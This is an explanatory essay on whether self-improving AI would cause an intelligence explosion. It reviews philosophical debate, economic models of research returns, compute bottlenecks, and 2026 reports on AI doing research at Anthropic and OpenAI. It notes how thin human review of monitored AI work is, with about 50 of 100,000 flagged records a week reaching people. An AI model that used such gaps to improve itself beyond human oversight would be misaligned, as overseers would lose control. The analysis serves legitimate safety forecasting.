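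Bostrom considers a case where recalcitrance (the difficulty of making a system more intelligent) falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by another unit. Growth is then hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a definite date, as in Solomonoff's model. In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. He thought the real transition would likely take between minutes and years, rather than decades.

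The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on recalcitrance. Bostrom's historical argument that it would fall starts from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If hardware and software advances doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months while human effort stayed roughly constant, then each unit of improvement must have been getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Economists have found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. Doubling the number of transistors also doesn't double intelligence. Bostrom's assumption of constant effort is a serious error, because the correct history suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

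Bostrom's other reasons are more modest. Engineers could tidy up the first emulated brain, give a system more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long. He notes that a machine could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and it "has only taken us so far". The comparison isn't quite fair, since no single person has read it all, but Thorstad is right that reading it would be a one-time gain.

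Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, frames the same question in terms of investment, asking how much intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. He illustrates the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. As in Turing's atomic pile, the outcome depended on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced, called *k*. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

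Yudkowsky uses this pattern to describe three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is less than 1, because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. Even millions of artificial geniuses would achieve only a little more than one genius would. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the returns arrive quickly.

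The delay before each return matters as much as the return's size. Fermi's reaction was slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late. With the same *k* and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast. Similarly, AI that improves its own software would have a much shorter delay than AI that needs new chip factories.

Yudkowsky thinks the evidence favours an explosion. He argues that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains can't have been getting exponentially harder to produce. He admits that this is "incredibly oversimplified", and two steps in human evolution are weak evidence about the hundredth step in machine design. His better argument is that people have invented farming, science and computers, but have never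 been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so the history of human economic growth may be a poor guide to what it would achieve. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow growth, but it doesn't establish that growth would be fast.

### How much evidence should the claim require?

Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so its advocates need extraordinary evidence. Showing that an explosion is physically possible isn't enough. He supports this by working out how fast intelligence would have to grow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, the same increase would take twenty years, which Thorstad considers too slow for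 an explosion.

The growth would also have to last, and a trend can hold for years before it fails. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model from 1960 fitted a hyperbolic curve to the growth up to then and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population followed the curve for years, but then growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at about 11 billion around 2100.

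The example is a good warning against extrapolation, but the burden of proof depends on which claim someone is defending. A thousandfold increase over twenty years may not be an explosion, but it would satisfy Chalmers's third premise, which allows decades, and it would be extraordinary to live through. People can also take a claim seriously without believing it. Chalmers writes that if an explosion had even a 1% chance of happening in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. Thorstad's standard of evidence is reasonable for predicting an explosion but too high for deciding whether to prepare for one.

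### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the United States, every inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern, and he argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty is in the problems rather than the researchers.

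But discoveries can keep coming quickly even as they get harder, if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. That is how Moore's law lasted so long. Human researchers are slow to train and limited in number, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its chips allow. Thorstad's point therefore weakens any argument that assumes constant returns, as Chalmers's does, but whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on how fast research effort and difficulty each grow.

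Bottlenecks raise a different problem, because a process can't run faster than its slowest necessary part. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole computation can never run more than ten times as fast. Many parts of AI research could impose this kind of limit, such as mining, building factories and generating electricity.

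This arithmetic rules out a thousandfold acceleration unless every part speeds up, but it doesn't rule out a tenfold one, which would fit ten years of progress into one. Thorstad's example supports his first claim, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but not the later claim in his summary that it would be enough to halt an explosion. Yudkowsky adds that an intelligent system, unlike uranium slowed by control rods, would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. It might not find any, and some delays are just the time an experiment takes.

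Physical limits will certainly stop the process somewhere. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. Walsh adds that some problems are beyond any computer, however fast. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to produce minds close to them. Hutter also expects the laws of physics to prevent infinite growth, but says that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would still transform the world. The limits therefore rule out a literal singularity, which few people defend, but leave plenty of room for superintelligence. Growth could still slow down long before reaching the limits.

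### What scale should measure intelligence?

Whether intelligence grows explosively depends on how people measure it. Walsh points out that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale and no longer looks explosive. Chalmers himself says that for almost any measure on which his argument works, there will be a rescaled one on which it fails.

Thorstad relies on a choice of scale in one of his own arguments. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. He argues that if intelligence grows like that, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow extraordinarily fast. He adds that chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers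 became 33 million times more intelligent.

But the Elo rating, the usual measure of strength at chess and Go, is itself logarithmic. A gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, whether the players are beginners or champions. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time. Its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds, and neither scale is more correct than the other.

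Chalmers suggests using only measures of intelligence that agree reasonably well with ordinary judgments. Yudkowsky would rather postpone defining intelligence, just as an early scientist could ask why fire is hot without first defining fire. He argues that if a machine can invent technologies that people can't, it doesn't matter whether anyone calls it intelligent. His approach is better for this purpose, because the consequences of an explosion depend on what machines can do and when. If machines do a year's worth of research in a month, that is true however we measure intelligence. Walsh's objection therefore defeats claims about intelligence growing by some percentage, but not claims about how long the work takes.

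### Intelligence and the tools that give it power

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) object to the argument by distinguishing intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems by using things such as technology. People today have far more techne than people did ten thousand years ago, though they are probably not much more intelligent. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that if machines overtook people in techne, this would probably happen over a long period, and that human organizations could keep control of the machines.

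A clever machine isn't automatically powerful, just as a brilliant person alone on an island can't make a computer chip. But a new AI system could use existing software, scientific papers and computers from its first day, so it would start with much of what humanity took centuries to build. When critics say that intelligence depends on bodies and culture, Chalmers similarly replies that engineers can give AI systems those too.

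The argument from variation is weaker. If techne varies widely, a machine has further to go from passing the least capable person to passing the most capable, but how long that takes also depends on how fast the machine improves. Jebari and Lundborg's objection is strongest against forecasts of sudden power over the physical world, where a machine would need factories and people's cooperation. It is weaker against an explosion in AI research, because most of that research takes place on computers.

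### One machine or the whole economy?

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the argument for an intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. Hanson argued against what they called "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind, though he didn't dispute that AI might transform the world.

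Hanson sees intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, each of which depends on its own well-tuned parts, so there is no single place to improve it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he likewise describes innovation as many small improvements with only an occasional large one. To pull ahead, a single project would therefore have to out-invent the rest of the world at thousands of things at once, while its competitors were using AI too. Hanson expected the gains to spread through the economy as companies traded and copied each other's improvements.

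Hanson's gradual alternative is still very fast. By his estimates, which Hutter reports, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. He thinks intelligent machines could bring the next jump, to a doubling every month or even every week. Yudkowsky's "intelligence combustion" is roughly this view, though he notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. So they disagreed less about whether growth would accelerate greatly than about whether one machine or project would get most of that growth.

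Yudkowsky's main reply is that companies have always traded inventions, but none could reinvest its profits in redesigning its employees' brains, so the past is a poor guide to a company that could. Neither man described the present situation very well. Hanson's objection concerned a small project with a tiny share of the world's resources, whereas a few very large companies with enormous stocks of chips now do most of the leading work. They can build on each new system internally before anyone outside sees it, which weakens his objection. But there are several of them, they hire each other's staff, and they have stayed fairly close in capability, as he would have expected.

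Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That now looks like a bad forecast, but his case for gradual growth doesn't depend on it. In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, he further objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually lead to AI++. Chalmers answered that scores were rising by about three points a decade. Three centuries of that would add 90 points, a large gain but far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a human.

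### A weaker claim that survives

Recent defenders of the argument have weakened its claims. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* examines the philosophers' criticisms and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that recursive self-improvement could credibly change AI systems' abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. This seems the right response to Thorstad, whose objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude and much weaker against a few years of unusually fast progress.

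*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, takes a similar position. It argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and almost as worrying. Unlike the first paper, it also argues that the strong version deserves serious attention, and supports this with a mathematical model of when such growth could occur.

When one author announced the paper on an online forum, a commenter questioned its assumption that running twice as many AI researchers doubles the research effort, since identical copies would share the same ideas and blind spots. The author answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava. A company that copies Ava gets someone equally talented every time, while a company that hires more people has to accept less talented ones as it grows. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would add a lot, but thought that a company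 staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory". Settling this would require running many copies of a real system on real research and measuring how much more they achieve.

### What argument alone can't decide

Some steps in the argument are conceptual, so they can be checked without experiments, and critics of the argument accept them. If each generation of machines improves on the last by at least a fixed ratio, their intelligence will eventually pass any given level, but if the improvements shrink fast enough, it will stay below some limit. If a method of building AI is extendible in Chalmers's sense, then by definition people will be able to build something better with it.

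The premises that decide the outcome are empirical. They concern whether machine learning can take AI well past the best humans, whether an AI system that is better at research can build a successor that is better by as much (the proportionality thesis), and whether skill at AI research brings other abilities with it. They also concern the speed of each generation, the severity of the bottlenecks, and whether people choose to stop. The proportionality thesis is the most important premise and has the least evidence in the philosophical literature, where its main support is a remark about Turing. Testing it requires measuring how much harder AI research becomes as it advances, and how much extra research each improvement in AI makes possible.

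## Would self-improving AI speed up or slow down?

Self-improving AI would speed up if each improvement added research capacity faster than the next improvement became harder to find. Economists measure this comparison with the returns to research, *r*. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the biggest disagreement is about what happens when a company has too few chips to run all its AI researchers' experiments.

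### A model with one number

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, introduces the model with an imaginary laboratory. Its chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

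If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the entire infinite series of doublings takes eight months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the doublings speed up because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

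The general model replaces papers with research effort. Let A be the level of software, measured so that A doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research. This could happen because each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, or because each one becomes good enough to do the work of two. Let R be all the research effort that has ever gone into the software. In suitable units, the model is:

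A = R^r

*r* is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort per year is proportional to A.

These two assumptions determine how long each doubling takes. For A to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. But the AI workforce is also twice as productive as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

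2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. In this idealised model, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. With *r* = 1.2, they would fit into about 55 months. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

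| *r* | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time to improve 32-fold | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 30 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 59 months | 27 years |

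Real limits would stop the series before it reached infinity. A fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, and signals take time to cross the hardware, so *r* would have to fall eventually. Forethought thinks software might improve enormously before then, but nobody knows how far the first AI systems that can do all AI research will be from these limits.

Progress can be fast for a while even if it later slows. Forethought considers a case where the first doubling of software takes one month and *r* = 0.7. Software would then improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when it wrote this, including the gains from their growing supply of chips. Later years would be much slower, but the first year would start from AI that could already replace every AI researcher.

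### How much harder ideas get

The model already includes the diminishing returns that Thorstad used to argue against an explosion. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last, so an explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) provides the best-known evidence that research productivity has fallen in many parts of the American economy, including crops, medicine and computer chips. It is the source of the eighteenfold fall in semiconductor research productivity that Thorstad cites. But over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. That implies a crude *r* of about 5. If AI workers could have done all the chip research, and their numbers had grown with chip performance, the returns would have been more than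 enough for progress to accelerate.

Across the whole economy, by contrast, Forethought points out that research effort has grown faster than income per person for decades, which implies an *r* below 1. Bloom and his colleagues' evidence strongly supports the general claim that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't show whether AI software is more like chips or more like the whole economy. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate *r* for AI directly.

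### Estimates of *r*

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast software improves with how fast the research behind it accumulates. They usually measure software improvement by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. Research effort is harder to measure, so studies count researchers or published papers instead.

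Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* posed the question as a choice between "foom" and "fizzle". It is hard to answer because Forethought's estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which progress speeds up. Its estimate is about 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and about 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a laboratory with fixed hardware. Measures of efficiency leave out new abilities, such as following instructions or reasoning step by step, and including them would raise *r*.

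A later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time. The paper assumes that software has produced half of recent progress and additional compute the other half, so three years of total progress from software alone would require about six years' worth of software progress at the recent rate.

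Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI give newer estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models by counting published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was large and the range of estimates included values below 1. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a technique that researchers developed for vision.

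Ho and Whitfill then tried data from a single company, OpenAI, from late 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort because they estimated that it made up about two-thirds of research spending. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96, very close to the threshold. This method leaves out research that OpenAI borrowed from outside, which probably grew more slowly than its own, so the true *r* may be higher.

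The rate of software progress is disputed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Replacing threefold with tenfold would roughly double *r*, because it means about 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6. On its own, the higher rate makes an explosion look much more likely.

But the same article gives a reason why all these estimates may be too high. Some software improvements help more with more compute. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at a small scale of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas could therefore come from applying a few old ideas to ever larger training runs. If a company could not add chips, that source of progress would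 end, however many researchers it had.

The experiments are weak evidence about today's leading models, because applying the results to them means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Some of the progress also comes from better training data, and an AI workforce might be able to produce more such data without more chips. Epoch AI's author came to think a software intelligence explosion was less likely, but still gave roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

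### If experiments need chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If a laboratory goes from a thousand researchers to a million but can still run only a hundred large experiments at a time, most of the new researchers will be waiting for results. They could choose experiments more carefully, but at some point more thinking might be a poor substitute for another test.

Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips increases effective research by only about 26%. The value of *r* that matters for an explosion then falls to a third of the original estimate, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Epoch AI's tenfold rate of software progress raises *r* for the OpenAI data to about 2, but a third of that is about 0.67, still below 1.

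Their calculation assumes that compute keeps the same weight as AI labour becomes abundant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. If σ is zero, the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio, such as one driver per lorry, and extra drivers are useless without extra lorries. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of the other.

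In their model, when σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for missing chips. Whether an explosion happens then depends, as before, on whether the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find. When σ is below 1, adding AI researchers can't raise research effort past a ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that even a constant number of human researchers could cause one. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

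They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research, then checked how compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute. They ran the analysis in two ways, and the answers were very far apart:

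- When they counted research compute by the amount of calculation, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips.
- When they counted it by the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the fixed recipe.

The two versions give different results because they measure the price of compute differently. One uses the price of a calculation, which fell a lot relative to wages over the decade. Companies spent a growing share of their money on calculations, as buyers do when they can substitute a cheaper input for a more expensive one. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the size of the largest models. Those models grew so fast that this price rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments,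 probably because they can't manage without them.

The disagreement is about what kind of experiment AI research needs. Forethought argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, which would let a company run more tests on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of near-frontier tests doesn't rise, because a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size but makes the largest models more powerful in the same proportion. This would matter less if small experiments reliably predicted results in large models. But according to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

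The data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second version, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts nearly the same data on both sides of the equation, which partly explains that version's excellent statistical fit. The first version has better data but leaves out the growth of the largest models. The study is more useful for showing that direct measurements of research compute are missing than for either value of σ.

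Even a firm limit on how much research effort can speed up progress could be high. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. That limit rules out runaway growth, but a pace of thirty years' software progress per year would shock everyone outside the company, even if it lasted only a few months.

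### A million researchers at once

Companies could also run into a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. Standard growth models leave out this limit, and imply that enough researchers could make progress at any speed.

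AI research has similar delays. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without making each run much shorter. A million AI researchers would also have to combine their findings and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell thinks copies of an AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. But the copies' biases are highly correlated, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

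In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly technology improves people's and machines' ability to divide up research. If this ability improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in this model but not sufficient. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how quickly this ability improves, so nobody can yet say which outcome is most likely.

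### When AI also improves the chips

All the calculations so far assume a fixed stock of chips, but a real company would keep buying more. AI could also improve chip designs and increase chip production, though these feedback loops, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish from the software loop, are slower.

The software loop is the most vulnerable to a shortage of chips. If compute carries two-thirds of the weight, doubling AI researchers alone increases research effort by 26%, whereas doubling the chips as well increases it by 100%. The chip-design loop has shown high returns, if the crude *r* of 5 for transistors is any guide, and the chip-production loop removes the shortage directly. A software loop that would stop on its own could therefore keep going as new chips arrived, though at the pace of the chip industry.

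In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research as a network in which progress in one field raises the productivity of research in others. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could overcome them alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

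They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough. That condition is demanding, since it covers physical work as well as coding. The six-year figure depends on the simulation's assumptions and isn't a forecast. But the result weakens one common objection to an explosion, because even if software progress alone would slow down, the whole system might not. It also suggests that people could have years of warning, since chips and factories are much easier to see than changes to a company's code.

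Ord gives a wider range of delays. An AI system might redesign its scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds. Designing a better way to train the next model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they soon run out of improvements. An agent that kept rewriting its own scaffolding while the model inside stayed the same would probably improve somewhat and then level off.

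### Explosion, speed-up or fizzle

People often treat any acceleration as a path to infinity, and the simple model encourages this, since the doubling times for any *r* above 1 add up to a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this is partly a result of the equation people choose. He starts from a general version:

rate of change of A = k × A^s

Growth is exponential when *s* is 1, and reaches infinity at a definite date when *s* is larger. (Ord calls this exponent *r*, but it differs from the returns to research. In the model above, *s* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so both have their threshold at 1.) If the right-hand side is A × log(A) instead, growth is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. Ord admits that such cases fall in a narrow range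 between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity.

The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system usually has to finish a better successor before the successor can do any research, so improvement comes in steps. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so A can never become infinite by a particular date, however large the improvements are.

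Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if generation times shrink fast enough that their total stays finite over endless generations, and the improvements add up without limit. Far exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total is infinite, so even enormous improvements won't produce infinite growth by any date. If they shrink only slightly faster, tiny and diminishing improvements can be enough.

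This matters less for safety than it might seem. In the earlier example with *r* = 2, software becomes infinitely good in about 20 months. If the AI workforce improves only when a new model arrives every three months, the software is only 28 times as good as at the start after 21 months, but 500 times as good after 27 months and about 9,000 times after 30. The fixed delay keeps the software from becoming infinitely good, but postpones the explosion by less than a year.

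Ord thinks a mixed pattern is quite plausible. Progress would begin at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI took over their work, each generation of AI would take less time and the growth rate would climb. Some experiments and training runs can't get any shorter, so the generation time would eventually stop falling and growth would settle into a new and much faster exponential. Progress would finally level off as the software approached some ceiling.

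That ceiling could be far below the highest possible intelligence. Silicon chips or neural networks might have limits of their own, and a system might lack data about skills that people rarely write down. Ord adds that even unlimited efficiency would not necessarily produce a machine that excels at everything. Much recent progress comes from training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. AI might improve very quickly at those tasks but remain worse than people at work that is hard to grade.

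Ord's analysis also limits what we can conclude from any estimate of *r*. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on returns over the whole path, including levels of AI that nobody has built. Returns above 1 today are evidence for an explosion, but returns could rise or fall later. Near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different outcomes, and the available measurements are rough. The estimate for OpenAI, 0.96 with large errors, is compatible with a fizzle, a long exponential or an explosion.

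A fizzle in the mathematical sense could still be dangerous. Ord points out that self-improvement could make AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of its growth. Companies would then make a decade of progress every year, and safety researchers and governments would have about five weeks to respond to each year's worth of progress.

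## How much AI research does AI already do?

The growth models of an intelligence explosion start from the point where AI does all the AI research, which no company has reached. By autumn 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of the research and development at Anthropic, and agents at OpenAI were working more hours than the research staff. People still decided what to work on. The most thorough outside estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI.

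### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development involves Claude, its own AI model. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes the method. Anthropic used a sample of its work records, chat messages and other documents from July to list about 15,000 model-development tasks, which it grouped into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated each task was.

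The levels come from Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where the AI works without human intervention. Between them are assistance, collaboration and "leading". According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), leading means that Claude can do most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" while people supervise. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work. It worked at the collaboration level or higher on over 90%, and did none of the work fully autonomously. Chan and colleagues estimate that Claude led 1% of the work five months earlier, and IT之家 reports that the share was below 1% in February.

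That rise doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much as in the spring. A task counts as led only once Claude passes a threshold, so if many tasks were just below it, a modest gain in reliability would have pushed them all over it at once. Two weaknesses in the method could also inflate the share. Claude grades its own contribution, and the list of tasks comes from written records, which may leave out work that leaves little trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers agree to drop an idea.

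"Supervised" work can also get less human review than the word suggests. Employees oversee the tasks they delegate, but the company-wide monitoring that backs them up sends very little to human reviewers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 conversation records a week for a further check, and that roughly the 50 most urgent go to a human reviewer.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) first measured how much its research organisation used AI. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000 each. These figures measure what goes into research, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to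 the total as one that finds a better training method that night.

OpenAI also looked at what the agents were doing. In January they mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of everything, especially giving technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for getting help from other teams, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where questions had increased to make up for it. One team had stopped holding its help sessions. These are small observations, but they show agents replacing work that people used to do, which we couldn't tell from running time alone.

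The November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

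These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. If they grow more confident and delegate harder work, the rate can fall while the agents improve. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If most of those were failures, the true rate was lower.

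Agents also needed a lot of help with longer tasks. Over the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can manage some three-day tasks and still fail at half of the three-hour ones, so someone has to check which tasks it has done correctly.

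### How good is AI's research judgment?

Most of the work in these figures is engineering. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes engineering from the work of a research scientist. Engineers write the code for an experiment, keep it running and fix its bugs. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get the available compute. If an AI system could do only the engineering, the pace of the company's research would be limited by how fast its scientists could work.

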